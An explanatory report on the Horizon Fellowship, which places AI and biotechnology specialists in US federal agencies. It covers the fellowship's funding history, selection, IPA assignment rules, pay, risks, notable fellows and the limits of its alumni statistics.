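# Horizon Fellowship Placements in US Federal Agencies

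## What the fellowship is and who pays for it

The Horizon Fellowship is a US programme that places specialists in artificial intelligence, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in government offices and think tanks, usually for one or two years. The Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon), a Washington nonprofit, selects the fellows, trains them and pays them with philanthropic money. The fellowship has three tracks: the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. Fellows on the executive branch track work full time in a federal department, agency or White House office (the host agency), which directs their daily work.

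A policy fellowship like Horizon's is part job and part apprenticeship. The fellow does ordinary staff work for a fixed term, and an outside organization covers the cost. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that started the fellowship, cited several precedents when it announced the program in 2021, including TechCongress, which places technologists in Congressional offices, and the science and technology fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS).

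### Why agencies take outside fellows

Agencies have trouble hiring these people themselves. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors by the charity Founders Pledge, attributes this to slow and confusing federal hiring and pay far below private rates. It adds that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government. That percentage is a poor measure of how large the gap is, because it comes from an organisation that was encouraging gifts to Horizon and leaves out everyone who learned AI without a doctorate. The complaints about hiring and pay are much less contentious.

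Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, emphasizes culture more than pay. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled recruiting in 2019 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Candidates who knew the technology were risky hires because they had no policy experience, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. On this account, engineers and federal hiring managers would often suit each other but never meet. A fellowship lowers the risk for both, since the office can try out a specialist without paying the salary from its own budget, and the specialist can find out whether they can tolerate government work.

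Staff cuts have since made the shortage worse. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported on federal agencies trying to keep up with AI with fewer people. The judgement in the title came from an IT official at the Department of Agriculture. A handful of fellows cannot make up for those losses. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that government needs the capacity permanently and in-house, and that fellowship programmes are too small to meet the need.

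### How the executive branch track differs

Agency fellows work in the executive branch, which carries out and enforces the law. In its 2021 call for applicants, Open Philanthropy expected them to research and analyse technology questions, write and edit policy documents, coordinate between departments, and brief senior officials. It listed possible hosts such as the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense (called the Department of War in Horizon's 2026 notices). Congressional fellows draft legislation, prepare hearings and build coalitions, generally across a broader range of subjects. Think tank fellows try to inform policy from outside government by doing and publishing research.

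The tracks also suit different people. The 2021 call asked agency applicants for strong expertise and the patience to handle bureaucratic relations within and between offices. Citizenship also matters more for agency placements. Permanent residents can work in most Congressional offices and think tanks, but executive branch posts are the most likely to require a security clearance, which can rule permanent residents out.

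Junior fellows are eligible only for think tanks, not federal agencies, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a repost of Horizon's latest call. They typically have under three years of full-time work experience and no PhD. The call also added a senior level for people with roughly twelve or more years of experience, who may lead workstreams and advise senior decision-makers. No level requires a policy background.

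Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows can switch tracks, spending the first year at a think tank and the second in an agency, or the reverse. Agency placements raise a legal question that think tank placements avoid, because the fellow does federal work as another organisation's employee. One answer is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a 1970 law that lets staff of nonprofits, universities and state or local governments work temporarily in federal agencies while still employed by their home organisations.

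### From Open Philanthropy to Horizon

The fellowship began as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of the movement's members prioritize catastrophic risks from AI and pandemics, and the fellowship's subjects match those priorities. In the 2021 call, Open Philanthropy wrote that managing the long-term effects of such technologies was among its top priorities, and that it wanted to help people interested in them test careers in US policy.

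Fifteen fellows started work in 2022, and Open Philanthropy listed the track and host of each. Ten went to think tanks, three to the executive branch and two to the Senate. Ten of the fifteen were AI fellows and five were biosecurity fellows, but two of the three executive branch fellows were in biosecurity. The three executive branch fellows were hosted by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Pentagon's policy office and a response unit of the Department of Health and Human Services.

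Open Philanthropy's grant page lists the cost of the first class as $2,869,940 and dates the award to January 2022. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* gives the same sum. Good Ventures is the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and it pays many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. The total is about $191,000 a fellow, which covers other costs of running the programme as well as salary.

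Some of the money went to fellows directly and some to their host organisations. For example, Good Ventures Foundation's tax return for the year to June 2023, *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, lists $9,750 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank that hosted one of the 2022 fellows, for "tech policy fellowship support".

Zwetsloot ran this first round. He had a PhD in political science and had worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI before joining the team that launched CSET, whose main funder was also Open Philanthropy. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had no charity of his own at the start and no experience running one, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project while he ran it independently. He said the plan was always to set up a separate nonprofit with several funders.

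That nonprofit was Horizon, founded in 2022. Its first tax return, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists two employees: Zwetsloot as executive director and Joan Gass as managing director and treasurer. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, was the board's secretary. Gass and Zwetsloot are now co-executive directors, according to a June 2026 profile by fundsforNGOs, a website for charities seeking grants. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, also lists Michael Kratsios as a board member. Kratsios now directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Such databases tend to lag behind board changes, so the listing is weak evidence that he still serves.

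### The money since 2022

Horizon started rich. The figures below come from its tax returns, as compiled by Civic Intelligence.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $222,005 | $11,715,985 |
| 2023 | $4,351,283 | $4,214,849 | $11,876,590 |
| 2024 | $13,091,933 | $5,243,974 | $19,945,170 |

Nearly all of Horizon's 2022 income was one gift from Good Ventures Foundation, which reported paying $11,837,990 for general support, meaning Horizon could spend it as it saw fit. Grant databases date the gift to 2023 because Good Ventures' tax year ended that June, but the money must have arrived by the end of 2022, because Horizon held $11.8 million in cash on 31 December.

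The amount also matches in the two organisations' filings. To show broad public support, a new charity must subtract the part of each large donor's giving that exceeds 2% of the charity's total support. Horizon subtracted $11,599,230, exactly the amount that a single gift of $11,837,990 would require.

That leaves $100,000. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile built from donors' tax filings, lists a 2022 grant of that amount from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. If the entry is right, all of Horizon's first-year income came from Open Philanthropy and groups connected to it.

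Horizon's funders are harder to identify after 2022. Grantable lists two large grants in 2024, $7,527,232 from National Philanthropic Trust and $3,398,603 from Vanguard Charitable. Both organisations run donor-advised funds, which are accounts that a person pays into and later recommends gifts from. The filing names the account's sponsor but not the donor. Together the two grants equal more than four fifths of Horizon's 2024 income, so these records don't show whether Horizon now depends less on Moskovitz and Tuna or, if it does, who has replaced them. The named donors gave much less. They include the David and Lucile Packard Foundation ($75,000) and the Maurice Amado Foundation ($25,000 over two years). The Chronicle of Philanthropy also named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund as an early supporter.

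Grantable's list includes $6,451,344 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. This entry cannot be right, because Horizon's income that year is already fully accounted for, and its 2023 income was smaller than the supposed gift. Without the entry, Grantable's total falls from $30.1 million to about $23.6 million. Horizon reported $29.4 million in income from 2022 to 2024, so the list names no source for roughly $5.8 million. Some of that may be interest, and some may be gifts from individuals, who do not file public returns of their giving. Good Ventures' single grant equals about 40% of the three-year income.

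The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. That figure doesn't match the returns for either calendar year. It may cover twelve months that span both.

Horizon says it accepts no government or corporate funding, fundsforNGOs reported. The filings list no companies as donors, which is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it. The rule still allows gifts from people who made their fortunes in companies. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon also works independently of its donors and turns away money from anyone who appears to want particular policy outcomes from the fellowship. Outsiders can do little to check this, especially when gifts come through donor-advised funds.

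Horizon passes some of its money on to other nonprofits. Cause IQ lists Horizon grants of $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress, both for fellowships, and $150,000 to AAAS for general support. Horizon still ended 2024 with enough reserves to cover almost four years of spending at that year's rate, so a fellow starting a two-year placement has little reason to worry about whether Horizon will get its next grant.

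### How many fellows

Horizon placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and early 2026, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a job notice with a February 2026 deadline. The notice put the 2026 cohort at 35, the largest so far and more than twice the size of the first. In another notice, which Mediabistro carried in January 2026, Horizon claimed that the fellowship had helped "100+" experts into roles. The most likely explanation for the difference is that only the higher number includes the incoming cohort, but Horizon did not say so.

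Horizon also says its programmes have together helped over 150 people into policy work. Those programmes include career advice and headhunting as well as the fellowship, so the figure doesn't show how many people have been fellows.

The 2022 class sent three of its fifteen members to the executive branch. Horizon's later totals combine all three tracks, and there is no published count of agency placements for each cohort. The first year's share of one in five is not a reliable guide to the 80, because that class was small and Washington's interest in AI has grown a lot since.

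### The AI Rapid Response Fellowship

In mid-2026 Horizon opened a second route into agencies, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. It was a response to a White House executive order and a national security memorandum on AI, which gave a number of agencies new security work at short notice. *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the Horizon post that launched the programme, reviewed the agencies one by one and found that several had too few staff for their duties. The Treasury, which had played little part in AI policy six months earlier, now had to set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find and fix software flaws. CISA had to issue binding cyber defence orders to civilian agencies and help design a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, but it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third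 acting director. Some agencies with important roles had at most a handful of full-time staff working on AI.

Horizon was recruiting when it wrote this, so it had reason to stress the shortage. Still, it seems right that one more expert can noticeably expand what such an office does if it has only three or four.

The new AI Rapid Response Fellowship differs from the ordinary Horizon Fellowship chiefly in whom it recruits. The Horizon Fellowship helps people move into public service, while the new programme seeks people who can contribute from the first day, according to the call as relayed by Ogar (2026) in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*. It encourages former government staff to apply. It places people only in the executive branch, on AI security work, and requires US citizenship. Fellows typically have two to six or more years of relevant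 experience, and senior fellows ten to fifteen or more. Applications closed on 22 July 2026.

Horizon also runs a fellowship for the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's effort to apply AI to science. The government has begun recruiting technologists directly through Tech Force, a programme that places them in agencies for limited terms. Tech Force was seeking about 1,000 people when Horizon launched the AI Rapid Response Fellowship.

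## How a fellow gets from application to an agency desk

Going from application to an agency desk can take a year. Applications for the 2027 cohort closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon Institute for Public Service asked for people who could start full time by August 2027, in a notice on a Rutgers University jobs site. Horizon picks the cohort but can't assign anyone to an agency. Fellows choose which offices to pursue, and each office decides whom to take.

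### Selection by Horizon

Applicants answer written questions, interview, provide references and complete a short paid work test. Horizon looks for expertise in a technology, which can come from a job, research, coursework or deep self-study, and says it values attitude and ability more than formal credentials. It planned to make most of its offers by the end of November 2026, according to the call that Binghamton University reposted.

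Agencies may be stricter about credentials. In an Effective Altruism Forum post under the name Technology Policy Fellowship, the team behind Open Philanthropy's original programme said it asked for formal qualifications mainly because host organisations tended to value them. A self-taught engineer could therefore win a place in the cohort and still struggle to persuade a hiring manager.

That first round also favoured people who shared the funder's concerns. The team wrote that it was particularly keen on fellows with Open Philanthropy's interest in the long-term effects of AI and biosecurity, and its application form had candidates explain how their plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals. Horizon now says it does not screen for ideological alignment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.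 Outsiders can't check this because they don't see how Horizon scores applications.

### Who can take an agency post

Agency posts are open to senior fellows and to fellows, who typically have at least three years of relevant experience or a PhD. Junior fellows are limited to think tanks. Horizon's call doesn't say why, but experience is probably part of the reason. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the call for the 2023 round, required agency applicants to have several years of professional experience. A junior fellow's first term is also only six months, and an agency can take that long to finish the paperwork.

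Citizenship narrows the choice further, and clearances are only part of the reason. Horizon generally requires fellows to be eligible to work in the United States, and Open Philanthropy told applicants in 2021 that permanent residents might qualify for certain agency posts. But the programme's team warned on the forum that executive branch offices generally hesitate to take non-citizens, so a green card holder who chooses this track is competing for a small share of its placements.

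A security clearance gives a person access to classified information. The agency that requests the clearance typically pays for the background investigation and makes the final decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process*. Horizon can't clear its fellows in advance, so a fellow without a clearance would normally begin the process only after an agency makes an offer.

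Vetting times are hard to predict. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts about 95% of federal background investigations, gives no standard time. DCSA warns in its *FAQs* that foreign contacts and extensive travel can lengthen an investigation, so fellows from AI research, an international field, may face longer waits. *Find a Job*, the Presidential Management Fellows Program's guide for its participants, allows a few weeks for a background check and several months for a clearance.

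Many agency jobs require only the background check. The Federation of American Scientists, which runs a comparable fellowship, says its fellows most often go through a screening and don't receive a clearance. Posts near the White House can be stricter. A White House budget office job reviewing agencies' use of AI, listed on the federal recruitment site USAJOBS, required at least an interim clearance before the first day. A fellow who already holds a clearance has an advantage with such offices. Ogar lists an active or past clearance as a preference for the AI Rapid Response Fellowship because it lets fellows start much sooner.

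### Training and matching

Training runs for ten weeks between January and March 2027, part time and remote. It covers how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis, and ends with a weekend in Washington where fellows meet people who already work on technology policy. Open Philanthropy's 2023 version took seven to ten hours a week, plus two weekends, and was meant to fit around a full-time job or degree. Fellows need that flexibility because their Horizon salary starts only when their placement begins.

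Matching follows in April and May. Fellows decide where to apply, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Agencies interview the fellows and can turn them down. Horizon says most fellows receive several offers and choose among them. It also says the host agency supervises and directs all of the fellow's work from then on.

Horizon slightly lowered its stated success rate during 2026. *Senior Program Associate*, a Horizon Institute for Public Service job notice with a February deadline, gave a placement rate of 100%. The call for the 2027 cohort, published that summer, gave a matching rate of "nearly 100%". The 2026 cohort was due to be matched between the two notices, so the most likely explanation is that at least one of its 35 members did not find a host. Horizon did not say how many fellows, if any, went unmatched or on which track.

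Even the old figure was a poor guide to agency placements, because it combined all three tracks. Open Philanthropy predicted in 2021 that nearly everyone would match, based on conversations with possible hosts and the record of similar programmes. It noted that TechCongress fellows had received seven offers each in 2020 and that 100 offices had wanted AAAS's 30 Congressional fellows in 2019. Both examples are from Congress, where hiring is much simpler. All fifteen of the first fellows matched, including the three who went to agencies.

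Under Open Philanthropy's rules for the 2023 round, finalists on the agency track had two months after training to find a host, and those who failed had to leave the programme. Horizon's matching phase is also two months long. Applicants would be wise to keep their jobs until they have a host and a start date.

Fellows can work at a think tank before they reach an agency. Brian O'Neil, who finished a master's degree in biological threats at Georgetown in 2025, was to start that June at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then move to the executive branch. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* gives no reason for the order, which could be due to a clearance delay, slow paperwork or a deliberate plan.

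### The IPA agreement

Stanford researchers Ho, Martin and O'Connell interviewed current and former officials about the IPA. They call its use "governing by assignment" and consider it second best to fixing federal hiring.

The host agency must first certify Horizon as an eligible nonprofit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, one of the nonprofit's principal functions must be to offer professional advice, research, education, development or related services "to governments or universities concerned with public management". Horizon's training of policy staff plausibly counts. The agency reviews the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, bylaws, tax status and evidence of what it does. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, doesn't approve individual assignments. OPM's guidance on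 the law, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, states that a certification is permanent and that other agencies may accept it, so the second agency to host a fellow should have less to do than the first.

An IPA assignee must also have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days in a career position. A fellow who joined Horizon's payroll on 1 July would not meet that test until the end of September, and a one-year fellowship doesn't look much like a career position. Horizon doesn't explain in its call how it deals with this. It could put fellows on the payroll earlier, or another eligible organisation could be the formal employer. Open Philanthropy did something like the second in 2022, when it paid some fellows by grant and others through a think tank or partner, depending mainly on what the host required.

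Before work begins, the fellow, the agency and the home organisation sign a written agreement. It sets out the fellow's duties, supervisor, salary, leave and benefits, the goals of the assignment, and how the two organisations will split the cost. It must also cover federal conflict-of-interest law, which applies to assignees. If the duties or the supervisor change significantly, the parties must amend the agreement.

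An assignee joins the agency either on detail or by temporary appointment. A fellow on detail is on loan, remains the home organisation's employee for most purposes, and has no access to federal health insurance or the federal pension. A fellow with a temporary appointment becomes a federal employee for the length of the assignment. Both kinds of assignee can run a project, hand out work and set deadlines, but can't rate, reward or discipline federal staff. These limits also apply to the senior fellows who Horizon says may lead workstreams.

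An assignment can last up to two years, and the parties can agree to extend it by up to two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to their home organisation for at least twelve months. Horizon fellows should rarely reach these limits, since Horizon funds them for two years at most.

The law lets the agency pay all, some or none of the costs of an IPA assignment, and OPM advises that whoever benefits more should pay more. Horizon presents its fellows as fully funded. By contrast, when Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University joined the Biden White House to work on AI, Georgetown kept paying him and the government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). An IPA assignment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that private money funds federal work.

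If an agency details a fully funded fellow to an established federal position whose minimum salary is higher than the fellow's, the agency must make up the difference. For example, a fellow on $130,000 in a position with a minimum of $142,000 would cost the agency $12,000 a year. The agency can avoid this by giving the fellow a set of duties that doesn't correspond to an established position.

### Whether every placement uses the IPA

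The public evidence doesn't settle whether every agency placement takes the same legal form. The Washington Examiner reported that Horizon had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) to place fellows in the Department of Defense, the Department of Commerce and the White House. But the same passage applied the law to fellows in the offices of members of Congress. The IPA regulation covers a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, and doesn't list members' offices. Because the article is imprecise on this point, it is weak evidence that all agency placements use the IPA.

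Agencies have options besides the IPA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Options for Federal Managers* (2023) also lists Schedule A(r), an authority for appointing people to temporary federal jobs through fellowship programmes. Senator Ted Cruz, writing to the Department of Commerce for the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), asked about the IPA, visiting scientists and "special government employees", who are temporary federal staff. Cruz also pointed out that agencies don't have to report their IPA assignments to OPM, so there may be no central list of them.

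The IPA is probably the main route, because it is designed for people who stay on a nonprofit's payroll. Still, fellows should ask which authority their host will use before they accept, because it affects their benefits, who employs them and how easily they can stay at the agency.

### What a fellow earns and costs

Horizon supplements the standard salary of $130,000 with $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for a move to Washington. For a fellow who moves, the total is up to $153,000 in the first year and $150,000 in a second year at the same rates, excluding payroll taxes and the cost of selecting and training the fellow. The base salary has risen about 24% from $105,000 in the 2023 round.

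| Role | Typical experience | Base pay |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellow | 3+ years or a PhD | $130,000 |
| Horizon senior fellow | 12+ years | $190,000+ |
| AI Rapid Response fellow | 2–6+ years | $170,000–$200,000+ |
| AI Rapid Response senior fellow | 10–15+ years | from $250,000 |

In Washington in 2025, the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, started at about $121,000 for grade 13 and $142,000 for grade 14, which are common grades for experienced specialists. Nobody on it could earn more than about $195,000, so an ordinary Horizon fellow earns roughly what a federal colleague would. The colleague also gets a pension and subsidised health insurance, in place of which the fellow gets the $17,000.

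The AI Rapid Response Fellowship pays at least $40,000 more than the ordinary fellowship for a similar length of experience. Its senior fellows earn well above the top of the General Schedule, so some will probably earn more than the officials who supervise them. Such pay may be necessary to recruit from AI companies, but it also makes it harder for these fellows to stay on as ordinary federal employees afterwards.

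### What can go wrong

Delay is the most predictable problem. IPA hiring takes three to six months on average from the first paperwork to the start date, and sometimes a year, according to Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*. The Partnership is a nonprofit that works on federal management, and its *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024) describes the programme it ran from 2021 to 2023 to bring private-sector experts into agencies this way. A fellow who accepts an offer at the end of May would need the process to take no more than three months to start by the end of August, and a clearance could add to the wait. During a delay, the start date keeps moving and the fellow receives no salary from Horizon. It makes sense to ask the agency early whether it has certified Horizon, who is drafting the agreement and when it will request any clearance.

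The host office may also change or disappear. CISA's recent staff losses show how quickly an office can shrink. Either the agency or the home organisation can end an IPA assignment at any time, and the rules require 30 days' notice only "where possible". Before an assignment ends, a reorganisation may bring a new supervisor or new duties that nobody has written into the agreement. Fellows should ask Horizon beforehand whether it would keep paying them while they looked for another host.

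A fellow's first term is twelve months, and under Open Philanthropy's 2023 terms the funder, the fellow and the host all had to agree to a second. If Horizon declined to fund another year, the agency could in principle take over the cost. But the fellow would have to remain Horizon's employee, because an IPA assignment ends automatically when the fellow's job with the home employer ends. A fellow who hears nothing about an extension as the end date approaches should start looking for other work.

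Becoming a permanent federal employee after the fellowship is more complicated than Horizon's advertising suggests. Horizon describes the fellowship as a way to launch a public service career, and says more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government roles. Under OPM's guidance, however, the IPA is not a tool for changing careers, and agencies should not offer permanent appointments to people assigned to them through it. The Washington Examiner reported that at least one agency fellow, a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, received an offer to continue working in government. The offer did not necessarily conflict with this guidance, since the fellow may have joined under another authority or competed for the job.

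## Where fellows have worked and what they did

Fellows have worked in at least six federal departments and the White House since 2022. Horizon often names the department but not the office. It also rarely gives dates, so each year below is the earliest for which public documents show a fellow at that host, and some fellows may have started earlier.

| Host | Earliest record | Work on AI or biotechnology |
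|---|---|---|
| Defense: policy under secretary's office | 2022 | Defence policy, including biosecurity |
| Defense: Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | 2025 | Funds new technology, including defences for agriculture |
| Homeland Security: CISA | 2022 | Uses AI in cyber defence and protects infrastructure from AI-related threats |
| Health and Human Services: Coordination Operations and Response Element | 2022 | Emergency response |
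| Commerce, including the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | 2024 | Controls exports of sensitive technology, including laboratory instruments |
| White House | 2024 | Office not named |
| State | By January 2025 | Arms control, including biological weapons |
| Energy: Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | 2025 | Connects the department's AI and quantum programmes |

The 2022 entries come from Open Philanthropy's announcement of the first class. The Horizon Institute for Public Service named Defense, Commerce and the White House in its 2024 call for applicants, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* Founders Pledge added State in an assessment that quotes Antony Blinken as Secretary of State, so it probably predates his leaving office in January 2025. The Energy office appears in Horizon's 2025 call for applicants, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

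Several of these hosts have changed since. The Defense Department has a new name, CISA has lost staff, and BIS has a new head, Jeffrey Kessler. BIS was still central to the argument over selling advanced AI chips to China in July 2026, judging by *Bureau of Industry and Security*, a page of commentary from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

The Energy office's current status is less clear. In 2024 its job was to help the parts of the department that develop AI, quantum and other new technologies exchange information, according to the Department of Energy recruitment notice *DOE STP CET 2024*. Horizon left the office out of the examples in its 2026 call, but it changes its examples from year to year, so the omission is weak evidence that the office has closed. Horizon's separate fellowship for the Genesis Mission suggests that it still wants to place people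 at Energy.

### Lisa Einstein at CISA

Lisa Einstein, the best-documented agency fellow, began her fellowship at CISA in the summer of 2022. She studied physics and dance at Princeton, danced professionally for several years and taught physics in Guinea as a Peace Corps volunteer. At Stanford she earned master's degrees in computer science and international policy and led a research team on disruptive technologies for H.R. McMaster, a retired general.

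Lisa Einstein joined CISA that year as executive director of its Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, according to GovConWire's *CISA Names Lisa Einstein as Chief AI Officer; Jen Easterly Quoted* (2024). In 2023 she became CISA's senior adviser for AI and began leading its AI work. In August 2024 CISA made her its first chief AI officer.

Before becoming CISA's chief AI officer, Lisa Einstein led the writing and implementation of the agency's AI Roadmap, according to Stanford HAI's *Lisa Einstein*. The roadmap was a plan for using AI in CISA's own cyber defence, protecting AI systems from attack, and limiting harm to critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI. As chief AI officer, she was responsible for similar work across the agency.

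It isn't clear when Einstein stopped being a fellow and became an ordinary federal employee. If her fellowship lasted two years, it ended around the time of her promotion, and she led the roadmap as a privately funded fellow. If it lasted one year, it ended in mid-2023, before or during that work. GovConWire noted that her LinkedIn profile listed a staff fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists. The federation may have been her formal employer while she worked at CISA, since Open Philanthropy paid some of its first fellows through partner organisations.

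Horizon hopes that offices will try out specialists and then keep them, and Einstein's career is a good example. It is much weaker evidence about the typical fellow, because she already had two relevant Stanford degrees and good connections, and might well have reached CISA some other way. The French-American Foundation's *Lisa Einstein* describes her post there in the past tense, so she appears to have left the agency.

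### Jess Rogers and Katarina Watney

The other two agency fellows of 2022 already knew government well. Jess Rogers, a lawyer, joined the Pentagon's policy office as a biosecurity fellow. She had worked on nonproliferation treaties at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where she led international projects for the Departments of Energy, Defense and State. Earlier, at the State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, she had helped promote norms on nuclear and biological arms control.

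Katarina Watney went to the response unit at the Department of Health and Human Services. She had previously worked at CRDF Global, a nonprofit, where she planned training on reducing nuclear threats. Before that, she was a government contractor and ran biological and chemical threat reduction projects for the Departments of Defense and State and other agencies.

Open Philanthropy published both profiles as the placements began, so they describe the women's earlier careers, not their work as fellows. Rogers may have worked on treaties and arms control, though this is a guess.

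For both of them, the fellowship looks more like a move from carrying out federal projects to working inside the department than a first step into public service. That is a reasonable use of a fellowship, but it means that an agency fellow who later takes a government job might have joined government anyway.

### The data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security

A data scientist who completed his fellowship at BIS researched "export controls and their ability to mitigate converged AI and bio risks", according to a Horizon profile that the Washington Examiner quoted. BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations. According to Lawfare, a national security law publication, these were originally designed for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications.

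That phrase reflects a worry that AI could help someone design or produce a dangerous biological agent. Export controls may slow sales of the chips used to train such systems or the machines a laboratory would need, though they can't stop knowledge from spreading. A data scientist is well placed to study which of these restrictions would reduce the risk.

His later job offer suggests that his managers valued the work. The Examiner didn't name him, date the placement or report what he concluded.

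### Liz Specht at DARPA

Before Liz Specht became a fellow in 2025, she had been senior vice president of science and technology at the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat. Her team there grew to 24 people. She has a PhD in biological sciences. These details come from Stackforce's *Liz Specht, Ph.D*, which appears to be a copy of her own online profile, so they are probably self-reported.

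She spent June to August 2025 at the Emerging Technologies Institute, where she argued to defence audiences that producing food with biotechnology matters to national security. In September she moved to DARPA's Biological Technologies Office to support its strategy and projects on resilient food systems, agricultural defence and biomanufacturing.

The office had begun some of this work before Specht arrived. In June 2025, DARPA asked for ideas on defending agriculture against natural and man-made threats, including early warning systems and rapid countermeasures (DARPA, 2025). She could have shaped what came next, but DARPA had already put agriculture on the agenda and set the direction of the work.

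Specht is now a vice president at Food System Innovations, where she leads work on sustainable protein, according to Good Food Institute's *Liz Specht, PhD*. Her time in government seems to have been a temporary post between two nonprofit jobs, though it may still have been useful to DARPA.

Brian O'Neil, who had worked at several biotech startups according to Georgetown University, was also due to start at a think tank that summer. Starting at a think tank gives an agency time to finish its paperwork while the fellow is working and earning. Three months is also about the length of the IPA's 90-day employment requirement. Horizon hasn't said that it arranges placements for these reasons, but applicants may want to ask whether a summer at a think tank is now a normal start to the agency track.

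The AI Rapid Response Fellowship doesn't yet have a comparable record. Opportunity Desk reported that Horizon wanted placements to begin as soon as possible after applications closed in July 2026. Even the earliest fellows could therefore have spent only a few months in their offices by December.

### What a fellow can decide

These placements involved different kinds of work. The BIS fellow did research, while Specht gave technical advice on programmes that other people ran. Einstein's roadmap was a plan for what an agency should do about AI, and her committee post was mostly coordination. Most policy jobs mix all of these, and a fellow who arrives to do research may spend much of the week getting comments on a draft from other offices.

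The host agency directs the work, so a fellow normally can't set the office's priorities or issue a document in its name. Supervisors decide which questions to pursue and whether a draft goes further. Only an official with the legal authority can make a rule or commit money. When BIS restricted exports of laboratory instruments in January 2025, for example, Under Secretary Alan Estevez publicly explained the purpose of the controls.

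Fellows still have some room for judgement. The person who writes a memo usually chooses which evidence to include and how to describe the options, and a busy supervisor may not know the subject well enough to notice what is missing. Fellows probably have more of this influence the more expertise they have and the fewer other experts there are in the office. It should be greatest for the new senior fellows.

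### What the alumni figures show

Horizon's main evidence of success is that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government roles. Horizon says their employers include the Departments of State and Defense and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology.

Founders Pledge had earlier reported that 100% of fellows who had finished were still in policy and public service. In its 2025 call, Horizon gave the 90% figure and also wrote that 100% of alumni had gone on to policy or public service jobs "or to graduate programs". The two numbers are compatible if the remaining tenth all went back to university. In a 2026 job notice, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, Horizon Institute for Public Service claimed only that "a large majority" stay. Some decline is to be expected as the number of alumni grows, and over 90% is still high.

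But the figure covers all three tracks, and "policy" is a broad category. A fellow who leaves an agency for a think tank or Congress would presumably count as a success. Whether Specht counts depends on how Horizon classifies a nonprofit job that touches on policy. Horizon also doesn't say how long people stay. Someone who took a federal job for six months and then joined an AI company could be part of the 90%.

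The bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group. Horizon selects people who want policy careers and are good enough to get them, and many would have found policy jobs without its help. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the finalists whom Horizon narrowly rejected also ended up in policy. The fellowship would then have raised the rate by about 20 percentage points, which would be a good result but far less than 90. If only 30% of them did, the increase would be about 60 points. Horizon knows who its finalists were and could check where they work now. This comparison would still be imperfect, because the people it chose were presumably somewhat stronger candidates.

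Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows and several others who work in US policy. All the fellows it spoke to felt Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue.

This is better evidence of an effect than the 90% figure because it concerns what fellows would have done otherwise, but it is still weak. People are poor judges of what they would have done in other circumstances, and fellows have reason to speak well of the organisation that pays them. Founders Pledge also didn't say how it chose its interviewees. It judged that it was too early to evaluate the effect on fellows' careers with confidence, when Horizon had placed just over 50 people. Its recommendation to donors rested more on Horizon's ability to find good placements, which the interviews support more directly.

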